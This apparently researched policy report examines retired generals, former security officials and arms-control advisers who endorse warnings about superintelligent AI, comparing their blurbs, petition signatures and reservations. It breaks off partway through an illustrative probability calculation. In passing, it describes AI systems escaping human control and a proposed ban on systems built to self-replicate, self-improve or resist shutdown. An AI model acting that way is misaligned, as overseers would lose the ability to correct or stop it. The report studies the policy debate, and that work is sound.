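# Security, military and nuclear-policy figures who back AI risk warnings, and what their support has achieved

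## Who the endorsers are and what they are endorsing

Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star US Air Force general, was the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office that coordinated the armed forces' adoption of AI. In 2025 he wrote a short recommendation for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of building AI that surpasses humans. He wrote, however, that he doubted AI development on its present course would lead to human extinction.

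Since 2023, and more visibly since 2025, a small group of retired generals and admirals, former White House and homeland security officials, and nuclear arms-control advisers have put their names to warnings about advanced AI. In this report, an endorser is a former or retired security, military or nuclear-policy figure who publicly backs such a warning. Campaigners want these endorsements because few voters or legislators can judge a technical argument about machine learning, but many know what a general is. The endorsements can therefore serve as elite cues, which are public statements by prominent figures that other people use as a shortcut in forming an opinion.

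### The dangers

The endorsers do not all mean the same thing by "AI risk". Three terms need separating.

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that organised a petition on superintelligence in October 2025, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". No such system exists, and forecasts of when one might arrive differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told readers to expect one within one to ten years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills.

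Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no reliable way to regain it. It can happen without anyone intending it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who favours a halt, told CBS News that he put its probability "way above 50%" over the next few decades if companies race to build superintelligent machines without any restraint. His estimate assumes a world without the policies he wants.

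Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for attack, fraud or repression. It can happen without superintelligence or any failure of control, for example when an AI system follows a criminal's instructions perfectly.

A security professional can easily accept misuse of AI as a danger while doubting that humans could lose control of it. Misuse is familiar to the profession because it involves a hostile actor acquiring a new means of attack, and analysts are used to asking who such actors are, what they can do and what would stop them. Loss of control involves no enemy at the start, and the case for worrying about it rests on a forecast about machines that nobody has built, which intelligence sources cannot confirm or refute. People who have spent years working on nuclear accidents and false alarms may be more receptive, because they can more easily imagine a complex system doing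 something its operators never wanted.

The two dangers also favor different policies. If the main worry is misuse by a rival state, it makes some sense to want one's own country to build the most capable systems first. Being first is worth much less if the builder cannot control its systems.

### Three kinds of experience

The generals and admirals have experience of deterring attacks and of planning for outcomes they consider unlikely. The most senior is Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who signed the October petition and had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama (Fortune, 2025). Shanahan's experience is rarer, since he had to deliver AI to military users. According to *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post by MIRI, the nonprofit where both of the book's authors work, several people in Washington were surprised that he had contributed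 at all.

The former White House, intelligence and homeland security officials mostly had to judge, from partial evidence, whether a threat deserved the government's time before it had done any damage. Susan Rice, who signed the same petition as Mullen, was Obama's national security adviser. Suzanne Spaulding was an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security and ran what is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to MIRI, she had earlier been executive director of two commissions created by Congress, one on weapons of mass destruction and one on terrorism. R.P. Eddy, a director at the National Security Council under Bill Clinton, has a background in counterterrorism.

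The nuclear arms-control advisers know about verification, which is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement when neither trusts the other. Any international limit on AI development would need to address verification early. The clearest example of these advisers is Jon Wolfsthal, who was senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council under Obama and now directs work on global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. He was also a White House official, so these groups overlap.

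None of this experience is expertise in how AI systems learn or why they fail. Shanahan comes closest, but he managed the military adoption of existing AI.

### Why almost all of them are former officials

Rules tightly limit this kind of statement by serving officials. The Pentagon's rules are the easiest to determine because the department publishes them.

The Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) requires a review before the release of official information on military matters, national security or any other subject of significant concern to the department. It also requires anything the department releases officially to be consistent with established national and departmental policy, so a serving general or civilian official speaking for the department could call for an international halt to AI development only if the government already held that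 position.

The same instruction lets serving personnel write in a private capacity. They must follow the department's ethics rules, submit the text for review if it meets certain criteria, and avoid harm to their duties or the department's functions. Staff and students at military colleges have more freedom. The department will clear their work even when they disagree with policy, as long as they describe the policy accurately, disclose nothing protected and do not put the department's interests at risk.

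Serving staff do sometimes endorse books. Erickson (2025) reproduced the recommendation he had given, as professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, to *The Arsenal of Democracy*, a book about deterring China. He praised its call to strengthen American defences, which a Pentagon employee can support much more comfortably than a book that wants AI development stopped.

Former personnel face a lighter version of the rules, which applies for life. The Department of Defense's memorandum *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024) sets out these rules. The department has extended the memorandum once, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of such documents under the department's new name, gives its expiry date as 8 November 2026. The memorandum affirms that current and former personnel have a constitutional right to express themselves publicly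 as private citizens. It makes review compulsory when a text both contains official information and relates to national security, or when the writer has signed a nondisclosure agreement that requires review. Official information includes anything a person learned because of their position.

Reviewers must receive a speech at least 5 business days in advance, an article at least 15 and a book at least 120. Their silence does not count as permission, and they may require a disclaimer that the views are the author's own and do not reflect official policy. A former official who answers questions in an unscripted interview needs no clearance but must still protect secrets.

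It is less certain whether a two-sentence book recommendation needs clearance. Under the 2024 memorandum it probably does not, as long as it draws on nothing the writer learned in office and no nondisclosure agreement covers it. But the Department of Defense, in its published answers to common questions, asks for any work that relates to military matters or national security, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* lists book reviews, interviews and remarks for panel discussions among the material the agency examines, so a cautious retiree would ask first. The purpose of the review matters more for AI warnings. The 2024 memorandum allows compulsory cuts only where protected information is concerned, not for disagreement with government policy.

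Members of the military also face legal limits on speech that civilians do not. In *Parker v. Levy* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of Howard Levy, an Army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. According to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026), the justices concluded that the armed forces depend so heavily on obedience that they can restrict speech in ways that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

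How far that reasoning applies to retired officers is now in dispute. Congress has kept military retirees subject to court martial, according to FIRE, a US free-speech organisation. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured Mark Kelly, a senator and retired Navy captain who had joined a video reminding troops of their duty to refuse illegal orders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* reports that Hegseth relied on two articles of military law, one on conduct unbecoming an officer and one on harm to good order and discipline. A federal judge blocked the punishment in February and, according to the Free Speech Center, found that Kelly's speech had full constitutional protection. Cole (2026), in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*, reports that at the government's appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges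 sounded unpersuaded by its case and the third showed some sympathy for it.

The case has nothing to do with AI, but it makes speaking out riskier for retired officers. In a brief supporting Kelly, 73 former admirals, generals and service secretaries told the appeals court that they knew of many veterans who were staying out of public debate for fear of official reprisal, according to Reason's *Pete Hegseth Wants the D.C. Circuit To Let Him Punish a Senator* (2026). They were supporting one side and gave no count, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is. It does suggest that a retired general who criticises government policy on AI takes a risk that a retired civilian such as Rice or Spaulding does not.

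Former officials can no longer make commitments on anyone's behalf. Mullen cannot speak for the Joint Chiefs, and Wolfsthal cannot open a negotiation. They keep the prestige of their old jobs and the knowledge they gained there, though that knowledge becomes outdated. People still in government may agree with them but keep quiet. MIRI, which promotes the book, reports that many members of Congress, executive-branch officials and their staff declined to comment on it publicly, often after praising it in private. Outsiders cannot check this account.

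### Forms of support, and what they commit a person to

Endorsers can back a warning in several ways, some of which require far more of them than others. It makes sense to rank these by how much of their own reasoning endorsers put on the record and how easily others can hold them to it.

The weakest form of endorsement is the blurb, a short recommendation printed on or with a book, usually at the request of the author or publisher. It takes a few minutes to write once one has read the book, and the publisher decides how much of it to print. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, leaves out Spaulding's remark that readers need not agree with the book's predictions. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, thought that people usually ignore blurbs, but that strong ones are unusually likely to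 help a book with a title like this one.

A signature on a joint statement commits the signer to a definite text, which a blurb need not do, but it leaves no room for reservations. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares signed the October 2025 petition although he would have written a different one, and he is probably not the only signer in that position. Signatures are also plentiful. Fortune counted a little over 1,000 names on the day of release, and the Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000. A handful of them account for most of the publicity. The organisers put ten names, including Rice and Mullen, at the top of the front page.

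A foreword requires more of the endorser, who has to explain over several pages why the book matters. In a signed article, the endorser also supplies the argument, and critics can answer it point by point. Testimony to a legislature and briefs to a court require the most, because legislators can question a witness and opposing lawyers can attack a brief line by line. The Pentagon's 2024 memorandum covers testimony and briefs that former personnel prepare in a private capacity.

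The form settles how much a person has staked. It does not settle what they have claimed, and three quite different claims can travel under one name:

- the risk is real
- the risk deserves serious attention
- a particular policy is the right response

A person can think a catastrophe improbable and still want governments to study it because the stakes are so high; Shanahan's blurb is close to this. A person can also be convinced that the risk is real and reject every policy on offer. Public statements also differ in whether they endorse a policy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published an open letter whose signatories acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI. Someone could sign that letter in good conscience and refuse to sign the October 2025 text, which the Center for AI Safety reproduced in its newsletter. Signatories of the later text call for a prohibition on developing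 superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

Retired officers who endorse AI books are not always calling for restraint. James Stavridis is a retired admiral and former supreme allied commander of NATO, and his rank influences readers just as Shanahan's does. He recommended *Algorithms of Armageddon* as essential for understanding why the United States must win an "AI arms race" with China and Russia, in a blurb on the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's page for the book.

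There are three main views of what this support is worth. The first is that it makes the warning credible, because people who judged threats for a living have looked at this one and have reputations to lose. The second is that it proves little, because the endorsers are not AI experts, and changes little, because governments can ignore retired people without consequences. The third is that it does harm, because talk of a threat to national survival, which scholars discuss as securitisation, encourages governments to build the technology before their rivals do. The second and third views conflict, since support that changes little cannot also speed up an arms race, but the first and third can both be true.

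## What the endorsers have said

Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, MIRI sent copies to people whose endorsement might help. Four former security officials sent back blurbs, which MIRI published in mid-2025. One of the staff who chose the recipients had thought Shanahan and Spaulding would probably disagree strongly with the book.

### The book blurbs

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They also propose an international halt. A reader can accept either the prediction or the proposal without the other, and the four officials responded to different parts.

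Jon Wolfsthal made the strongest statement, calling the book a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" wipe out humanity. He urged governments to recognise the risks and act together. He was describing what would happen if someone built such a system, and did not say when that might be or how likely anyone is to succeed.

Jack Shanahan doubts that AI's present course will lead to extinction. He may think that people would survive superintelligence, or that companies are not on course to build it, but his three-sentence blurb does not say which. If he doubts that companies will build it, he and Wolfsthal do not contradict each other.

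Shanahan then qualified his scepticism, which he said might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part". In American security circles, the phrase recalls the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which listed imagination among the government's main failures. He recommended prudent steps against worst-case outcomes and wrote that the authors' proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. Because he recommended only that the proposals be considered, he could later reject them all without contradicting himself.

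Suzanne Spaulding gave a more limited endorsement. She called the subject an "incredibly serious issue" that demands attention, and told readers that they could enjoy the book without agreeing with its "predictions or prescriptions". She endorsed neither the book's forecast nor its policy proposals, and recommended only reading it and thinking about the problem.

R.P. Eddy's blurb is the most emphatic and the least specific. "I wish this wasn't real," he wrote, and he told readers to "demand the guardrails" without naming any. He also said that he would keep betting on humanity. He seems to accept that the danger exists, but it is impossible to tell whether he supports a halt, a licensing system or some lighter rule.

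Eddy worked on counterterrorism under Clinton as a director on the staff of the National Security Council. Directors each cover a region or a subject, usually under a senior director. The national security adviser leads the staff, and the president chairs the council. Wolfsthal, as a senior director, ranked a step above Eddy, and Susan Rice later led the whole staff. The blurb describes Eddy as "former Director, White House, National Security Council", and in the text below it MIRI calls him "Director of the White House National Security Council", which sounds as if he ran it. His White House experience is relevant, but his job was much more junior than the publicity implies.

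None of the four mentioned terrorists, criminals or hostile states, which is a little surprising because misuse is the AI danger people in their profession find easiest to accept. The most likely explanation is that they were recommending a book about loss of control and kept to its subject.

### The open letters

The joint statements on AI vary a lot in what they ask for.

The shortest is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023. Its one sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't propose a policy or estimate a probability. The organisers kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show worried people how many others shared their concern.

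Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement but explained two days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He considered it a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking over. Two years later, in a blurb for Yudkowsky and Soares, he told both sceptics and believers to understand their arguments. Schneier has never held the kind of security post that this report requires of an endorser, but his case shows that not everyone who signed the statement believed AI could cause extinction.

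Some older statesmen were making a different argument at about the same time. Henry Kissinger spent part of his last year calling for talks between Washington and Beijing on AI. In February 2024 The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter asking governments for long-term leadership on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. AI was only one of the four problems, so the signers did not necessarily all have a settled view about superintelligence.

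The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, was more concrete. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) gives governments until the end of 2026 to agree on a set of red lines, which are limits that no developer or user may cross. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted "clear and verifiable" limits that built on existing international frameworks and promises companies had already made.

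Limits on how people use AI are harder to verify than limits on how AI systems behave. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *Global call for AI red lines*, a red line could forbid AI systems from doing something, even on request, or forbid people from using AI for something. The examples include bioweapon design and mass surveillance. An inspector might test a system for a forbidden behaviour, but to catch a forbidden use, one state would have to watch another state's agencies, which is closer to traditional intelligence work.

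The call attracted more former political leaders than security officials. The campaign's site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists more than 300 prominent figures, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Semafor names Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and the encyclopaedia entry adds Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. Santos has the strongest security background of the three, as he was Colombia's defence minister during its war with the FARC guerrillas. Robinson chaired The Elders when it published its 2024 letter and Santos succeeded her later that year, so their support for the Red Lines continues the group's earlier work.

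Red Lines signatories want an international agreement with a deadline. They do not say that superintelligence would kill everyone. The concerns in the opening text range from engineered pandemics and disinformation to mass unemployment, so a person who thought misuse was the whole problem could comfortably sign it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month later the Future of Life Institute went much further in a 30-word petition that Mullen and Rice signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

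That page is dated 27 March 2026, but Fortune covered the launch on 22 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute gives the same date in its newsletter. The March date is probably from a later republication of the original press release.

The petition would keep the prohibition in place until scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and the public supports building it. Both conditions are hard to apply. The petition does not specify who would decide when scientists agree, or how much agreement would be enough. Scientists would also have to judge how companies will behave, as well as what is technically possible. Public support is easier to measure, but the petition does not specify which public. In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the petition, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

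The petition's largest gap for a former security official is probably that it doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition. A ban in the United States alone would leave China free to continue, and an international ban would need inspection. Signatories could have had either in mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to an ordinary demand for adequate safety measures. Other signatories may well have meant a ban.

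The preamble, quoted at length in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, is more cautious than the demand. It states that the race to build superintelligence "has raised concerns", ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security risks and possible extinction, but it does not claim that any of these outcomes is likely. Mullen or Rice could therefore have signed because of any one of these concerns.

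Neither of them appears to have said which. The institute's press release has a section of comments from nine signatories, but none are from Mullen or Rice. The release simply presents Mullen as a national security figure, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* groups the pair as former national security officials. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to its publisher.

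Their silence matters because they held higher offices than any other Americans in the record. Mullen led the Navy from 2005 to 2007 and chaired the Joint Chiefs until 2011, according to *Admiral Michael G. Mullen, USN (ret.)*, a biography published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. He left office more than a decade before the current generation of AI systems. It would be useful to know whether he reached his view through a comparison with nuclear weapons or through briefings from AI researchers. His signature shows that he was willing to put his name to a prohibition, but not why.

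Two lesser-known signatories explained their reasons. Wolfsthal wrote that the debate should not be a contest between doomers and optimists, because artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work) is a problem all of humanity shares. He added that it "must not be unleashed" until its developers and their funders know it cannot escape human control.

This statement is clearly about loss of control, and it is firmer than his blurb. It also differs from the petition he was signing. "Unleashed" most naturally means released, whereas the petition prohibits development. He also makes the decision depend on what developers and funders know, and doesn't mention public support. A company that built a superintelligence and kept it locked up until it had proof of control could satisfy Wolfsthal's sentence but would violate the petition. He may have been writing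 loosely, since his support for the stricter text is on record.

Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, wrote that "prudence demands we listen" because AI researchers were warning of extinction and technology executives were building bunkers. Like Shanahan, he relied on the idea that a serious enough warning deserves a response even from people who cannot judge it themselves. Shanahan concluded that the proposals deserved study, while Beall went further and signed a call for a prohibition.

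Two of the signatories from outside the United States, Beatrice Fihn and Robinson, have a background in disarmament or international security. Fihn, who is Swedish, led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. Hardin lists her as a Nobel laureate, although the prize went to the organisation. Fihn has campaigned to ban a weapon that governments already have, so a ban on something nobody has built yet may seem modest to her by comparison. Robinson wrote that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens the foundations of our common humanity, but she also praised what AI could do for human rights, inequality and the environment.

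Serving politicians can be more guarded than the text they sign. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, signed a call for prohibition, but in the comment Zvi quotes, he wrote that developers and policymakers must consider the potential danger of superintelligence.

### What they did next

Rice is the clearest case of an endorser going further. In March 2026 she endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose text the Future of Life Institute dates to 26–28 January in New Orleans. Many of its 33 short clauses, grouped under five headings, have nothing to do with security. The declaration opposes AI monopolies and legal personhood for AI, and calls for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

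The declaration repeats the October petition's call to prohibit superintelligence, but the petition required a scientific consensus that developers *will* build it safely, and the declaration requires only a consensus that they *can*. This condition is easier to meet, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists while doubting that every company would use it. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this. Another clause would forbid systems designed so that they can replicate themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This clause is the closest in the document to the traditional concerns of nuclear policy.

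Fihn also endorsed the declaration, as did Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Another endorser gives his job as chief of an information technology division in the US Army, which would make him one of the few endorsers currently employed by the armed forces. The list contains many duplicate entries, so the organisers may not be checking it closely.

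It is uncertain whether Mullen joined them. The Mainstream (2026), an Indian weekly, names him among the signatories with Rice and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump. Rice and Bannon are among the first three names on the declaration's own page, but Mullen is not among the prominent names that follow. The weekly may have confused the declaration with the October petition, which all three signed. Without better evidence, it is safer to credit him only with the October signature.

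Shanahan next wrote a foreword to a survey of officials. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the survey's results that September in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*.

Wolfsthal helped to lead a project on AI and global security at the Federation of American Scientists. Yong-Bee Lim, the associate director, led the project, and more than 300 people attended its workshops on nuclear risk, biosecurity, cyber security and the military use of AI. The resulting report, *Converging Risks*, came out in May 2026. Wolfsthal had left his post by then, and he is thanked in the acknowledgements as the former director of global risk.

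Lim and his colleagues are much less certain in the report than Wolfsthal is in his blurb. They describe three views of where AI is going. On the "mirage" view, the technology is overhyped, and the dangers are fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable, like electricity, and harm comes from careless adoption and from giving new capabilities to more people. On the "autonomous power" view, present systems may lead to superhuman ones that escape human control, possibly with existential consequences. Lim and his colleagues do not choose between the last two views. They look for policies that would be sensible under either, because they think waiting for definitive evidence could be risky.

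They then apply a formula that security analysts already use:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in machines, institutions or oversight, and consequence is the resulting damage. Risk is the product of all three, so a large cut in any one lowers the risk. A government that cannot stop a hostile state from acquiring AI tools can still protect its power grid or prepare its hospitals.

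The formula fits misuse well but fits loss of control less neatly, as the authors recognise, because at the start there is no hostile actor to count as the "threat". They answer that the categories can merge. Poor oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability, and if the system escapes because of it, the system becomes the threat. This lets security professionals discuss loss of control in their own vocabulary, though it does not show how probable it is.

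The recommendations are mostly about capacity. They call for agencies to hire technical staff and test companies' claims for themselves. They also call for better security for AI models, compulsory incident reporting, and limits on access to capabilities that favour attackers. For military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons, they propose approval procedures that become stricter as the risk rises, with independent review, audit logs and tests of how human operators behave. The summary of recommendations does not include a prohibition on superintelligence. Oliver Stephenson, who was on the core team, endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, which does include one.

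The Future of Life Institute paid for the report and took part in the workshops, although the authors state that the views are their own. It also organised the October petition, promoted the Pro-Human Declaration and joined The Elders in the 2024 letter. Apart from the blurbs and the Red Lines call, most of this record comes from the institute's efforts to recruit supporters. The appearance of a name such as Rice or Fihn on two of its lists is better evidence of a continuing relationship than of two separate judgements about AI.

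Pranay Vaddi's concern about AI differs from Wolfsthal's, although he later held almost the same job, as senior director for arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation at the National Security Council. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview with him, covers how much of nuclear command and early warning to automate with AI, and whether faster analysis would calm a crisis or speed it up. He recalled that people who work on nuclear weapons tended to ask why they needed to discuss AI at all when they had so many other problems, such as how many weapons the country needs. His concern about AI in nuclear systems is practical and near-term, and people can share it without having any opinion on superintelligence.

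Nobel laureates issued the *Rome Declaration*, which warns about AI in nuclear systems, in July 2026. nuclear-news' *Nobel Laureates warn about AI and nuclear weapons* (2026) quotes it as describing "an equally dangerous AI race" alongside the nuclear one. In September, The Elders co-sponsored a forum in New York on autonomous weapons where, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. The institute also lists a joint statement from September by heads of state on controlling frontier (most capable) AI models.

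As of early October 2026, none of the former officials is known to have withdrawn support. This is weak evidence of conviction, because most of them have said too little to have anything specific to retract.

### Which claim they back

The table lists the main figures by the date of their first endorsement. "Attention" means the claim that the risk deserves serious attention.

| Name | Highest relevant office | Date | Form of support | Claim backed | Reservations |
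|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Shanahan | First director, Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Mid-2025 | Blurb | Attention | Doubts that the current path leads to extinction |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Mid-2025 | Blurb | Attention | Readers need not accept the predictions or the policy |
| R.P. Eddy | A director on the National Security Council staff | Mid-2025 | Blurb | Risk is real; unnamed guardrails | Still "betting on humanity" |
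| Jon Wolfsthal | Senior director, National Security Council | Mid-2025; October 2025 | Blurb; signature with comment | Risk is real; prohibition | Own comment concerns release more than development |
| Juan Manuel Santos | President of Colombia; earlier defence minister | September 2025 | Signature on Red Lines call | International limits | None found |
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland | September and October 2025 | Two signatures, one with comment | International limits; prohibition | Sees great promise in AI |
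| Mike Mullen | Chairman, Joint Chiefs of Staff | October 2025 | Signature | Prohibition | None found; no reason given |
| Susan Rice | National security adviser | October 2025; March 2026 | Two signatures | Prohibition; wider programme | None found; no reason given |
| Mark Beall | Pentagon AI policy official | October 2025 | Signature with comment | Prohibition, as a precaution | Objects to superintelligence "without proper safeguards" |
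| Beatrice Fihn | Head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons | October 2025; March 2026 | Two signatures | Prohibition; wider programme | None found |

Seven of these people are former American officials. All seven say or imply that the risk deserves serious attention, and this is the only claim they all share. Only Wolfsthal and Eddy wrote in their own words that the danger is real, and only Wolfsthal praised the argument that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

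Four of the seven, Wolfsthal, Mullen, Rice and Beall, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Surprisingly, fewer have described the danger in their own words than have backed this drastic remedy. Most of the difference is probably due to the form of support, since signers of the petition had no room to express reservations. Shanahan and Spaulding could choose their own words, and both distanced themselves from the book's forecast.

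## The case for and against giving these endorsements weight

These endorsements could be evidence, if support from Mullen or Wolfsthal gives other people a reason to think a warning is true. They could also be political cover, if they let serving politicians voice the same worry without looking foolish. They can provide cover without being good evidence, because a false warning with impressive backers gives a politician as much cover as a true one.

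### The case for treating them as evidence

A security official's standing rests largely on a reputation for sober judgement. Someone who has spent a career telling presidents which threats to take seriously risks that reputation by praising a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and presumably wouldn't do it lightly. This is why MIRI so heavily promoted the blurbs from Shanahan and the other security professionals.

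The risk to endorsers' reputations is almost entirely ridicule at the start, because later events are unlikely to embarrass them. The book's forecast applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence, so thirty years without one would not refute it, whereas an analyst who predicts an invasion by June can be plainly wrong in July. The risk also falls as more people join. Mullen signed the petition alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Branson and many others, according to Fortune.

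The endorsers also have no obvious stake in selling AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, as Zvi notes, but a sceptic can take an AI company's warning as a boast about its product's power. That charge is harder to make against a retired admiral. The endorsers may still have other interests. Wolfsthal's think tank took money from the Future of Life Institute for its *Converging Risks* report, and neither the blurbs nor the petition came with declarations of interest. This doesn't show that money influenced anyone's opinion, but readers have to take the endorsers' independence on trust.

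The best argument for listening to these figures is probably their experience with catastrophic risks. They are used to judging threats on partial evidence, and governments are in roughly the same position with superintelligence. That experience is a good reason to trust them when they say the risk deserves serious attention, but a much weaker reason to trust them on how likely extinction is.

The Future of Life Institute puts more weight on the range of people who signed. Hardin calls the statement's signatories an "unprecedented and politically diverse coalition" and presents the statement and the institute's poll as signs of growing global consensus. On this argument, the security officials matter because they have so little in common with the actors, evangelical leaders and computer scientists who also signed.

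### Expertise and retirement

None of this makes the endorsers experts on how training shapes an AI system's goals, or on whether engineers could spot a dangerous goal in time. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares reports that most people working in AI, who are closer to the technology, declined to comment on the book. He does not explain why. They may have disagreed with it, disliked its tone or worried about how their employers would react.

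Supporters can reply that the officials don't need to settle the technical question. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, also signed the October petition, and Soares advises campaigners to point to Nobel laureates and leading researchers when somebody dismisses the danger. The officials add a judgement about how to respond when experts give a warning that nobody can yet confirm.

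This is a good reply, but if the officials are relying on the researchers, they will be wrong whenever the researchers are, so their agreement is little help in deciding whether the researchers are right. Researchers also disagree about extinction, and a career in arms control does not equip anyone to judge who is correct.

Another complaint is that the endorsers are retired, so their knowledge is old and they risk little by speaking out. Defense One (2021), criticising a letter by retired flag officers, argued that the military they had served in "now belongs to history". The Bulwark's *Military Officers Should Stay Out of Politics* criticised a letter whose signatories had an average age of 80 and whose only four-star officer had left the Navy in 1992. Most of the AI endorsers are much closer to government than that, although Mullen stepped down long before today's AI systems existed.

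A serving general could wreck his career by calling for a ban on superintelligence, a risk that a retired general doesn't face. In *Speaking Out*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2023) found that retired officers face few formal limits on their political speech, and that those limits are loosely enforced. They also describe a common criticism that retired officers who endorse candidates lend their rank to a campaign but never have to face voters themselves.

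A government can still punish a retired officer, as Hegseth's censure of Kelly shows. Former civilian officials can lose their security clearances, and the threat is partly financial because many need a clearance for consulting work. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 175 former officials had signed open letters against Donald Trump's decision to revoke the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director. But Kelly and Brennan had clashed with the president or his defence secretary, and nobody appears to have punished a former official for warning about superintelligence.

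Some evidence also suggests that retired officers speak out for reasons of conscience. Brooks and her colleagues surveyed nearly two dozen retired flag officers, who described the decision as a personal one about their duties to the military, their oath and their moral compass. They gave little weight to pressure from fellow officers or the prospect of changing anyone's mind. However, the survey was about partisan politics, and the researchers caution that people may describe their motives in a flattering way. If the AI endorsers are similar, they probably believe what they signed, but they could still be mistaken.

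### Who was asked, and who refused

Readers also see only the people who said yes. Sean Manning, who runs Simon & Schuster's flagship imprint, announced in Publishers Weekly that from 2025 the imprint would stop requiring authors to collect blurbs. He described the practice as favour trading that often rewards connections over talent. He said that writers who turn him down apologise and say they are taking a break from blurbs, and that hardly anyone says anything unkind. These refusals don't appear on the book jacket, so a reader who sees four admiring quotations cannot tell whether the publisher asked five people or fifty.

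The complaint about favours applies more to novelists than to former officials. A novelist who praises a colleague's book may want the same in return, but Spaulding and Eddy had no obvious use for a blurb from Yudkowsky. According to Soares, MIRI also had no earlier relationship with many of the people who praised the book. He also said how many people had refused, which publishers rarely do.

Soares thought MIRI had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time, which Soares admitted might have been a polite refusal. He and his colleagues got a much lower response to unsolicited emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and most elected officials declined to comment.

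The count is useful but rough, because Soares was working from memory and says the team's table of everyone it had approached "quickly devolved into chaos". His figures also don't quite match MIRI's earlier post, which printed four blurbs from security professionals and is missing two of the five strong ones. He may have been counting Schneier, or blurbs that arrived later. The October petition offers even less evidence, because the Future of Life Institute's press release names people who signed but gives no figure for those who declined.

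### An invented example

A made-up example shows why the refusals matter so much. Suppose a campaign asks former officials to endorse a warning. Each official decides independently, agreeing with probability 0.3 if the warning is sound and 0.1 if it is unsound. A reader who initially gives the warning a 10% chance of being sound then learns that at least four officials agreed.

Take the case where the campaign asked five people. Either exactly four agreed or all five did. There are five ways to get exactly four, because any one of the five could be the person who refused. The probabilities are therefore:

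if sound: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0308

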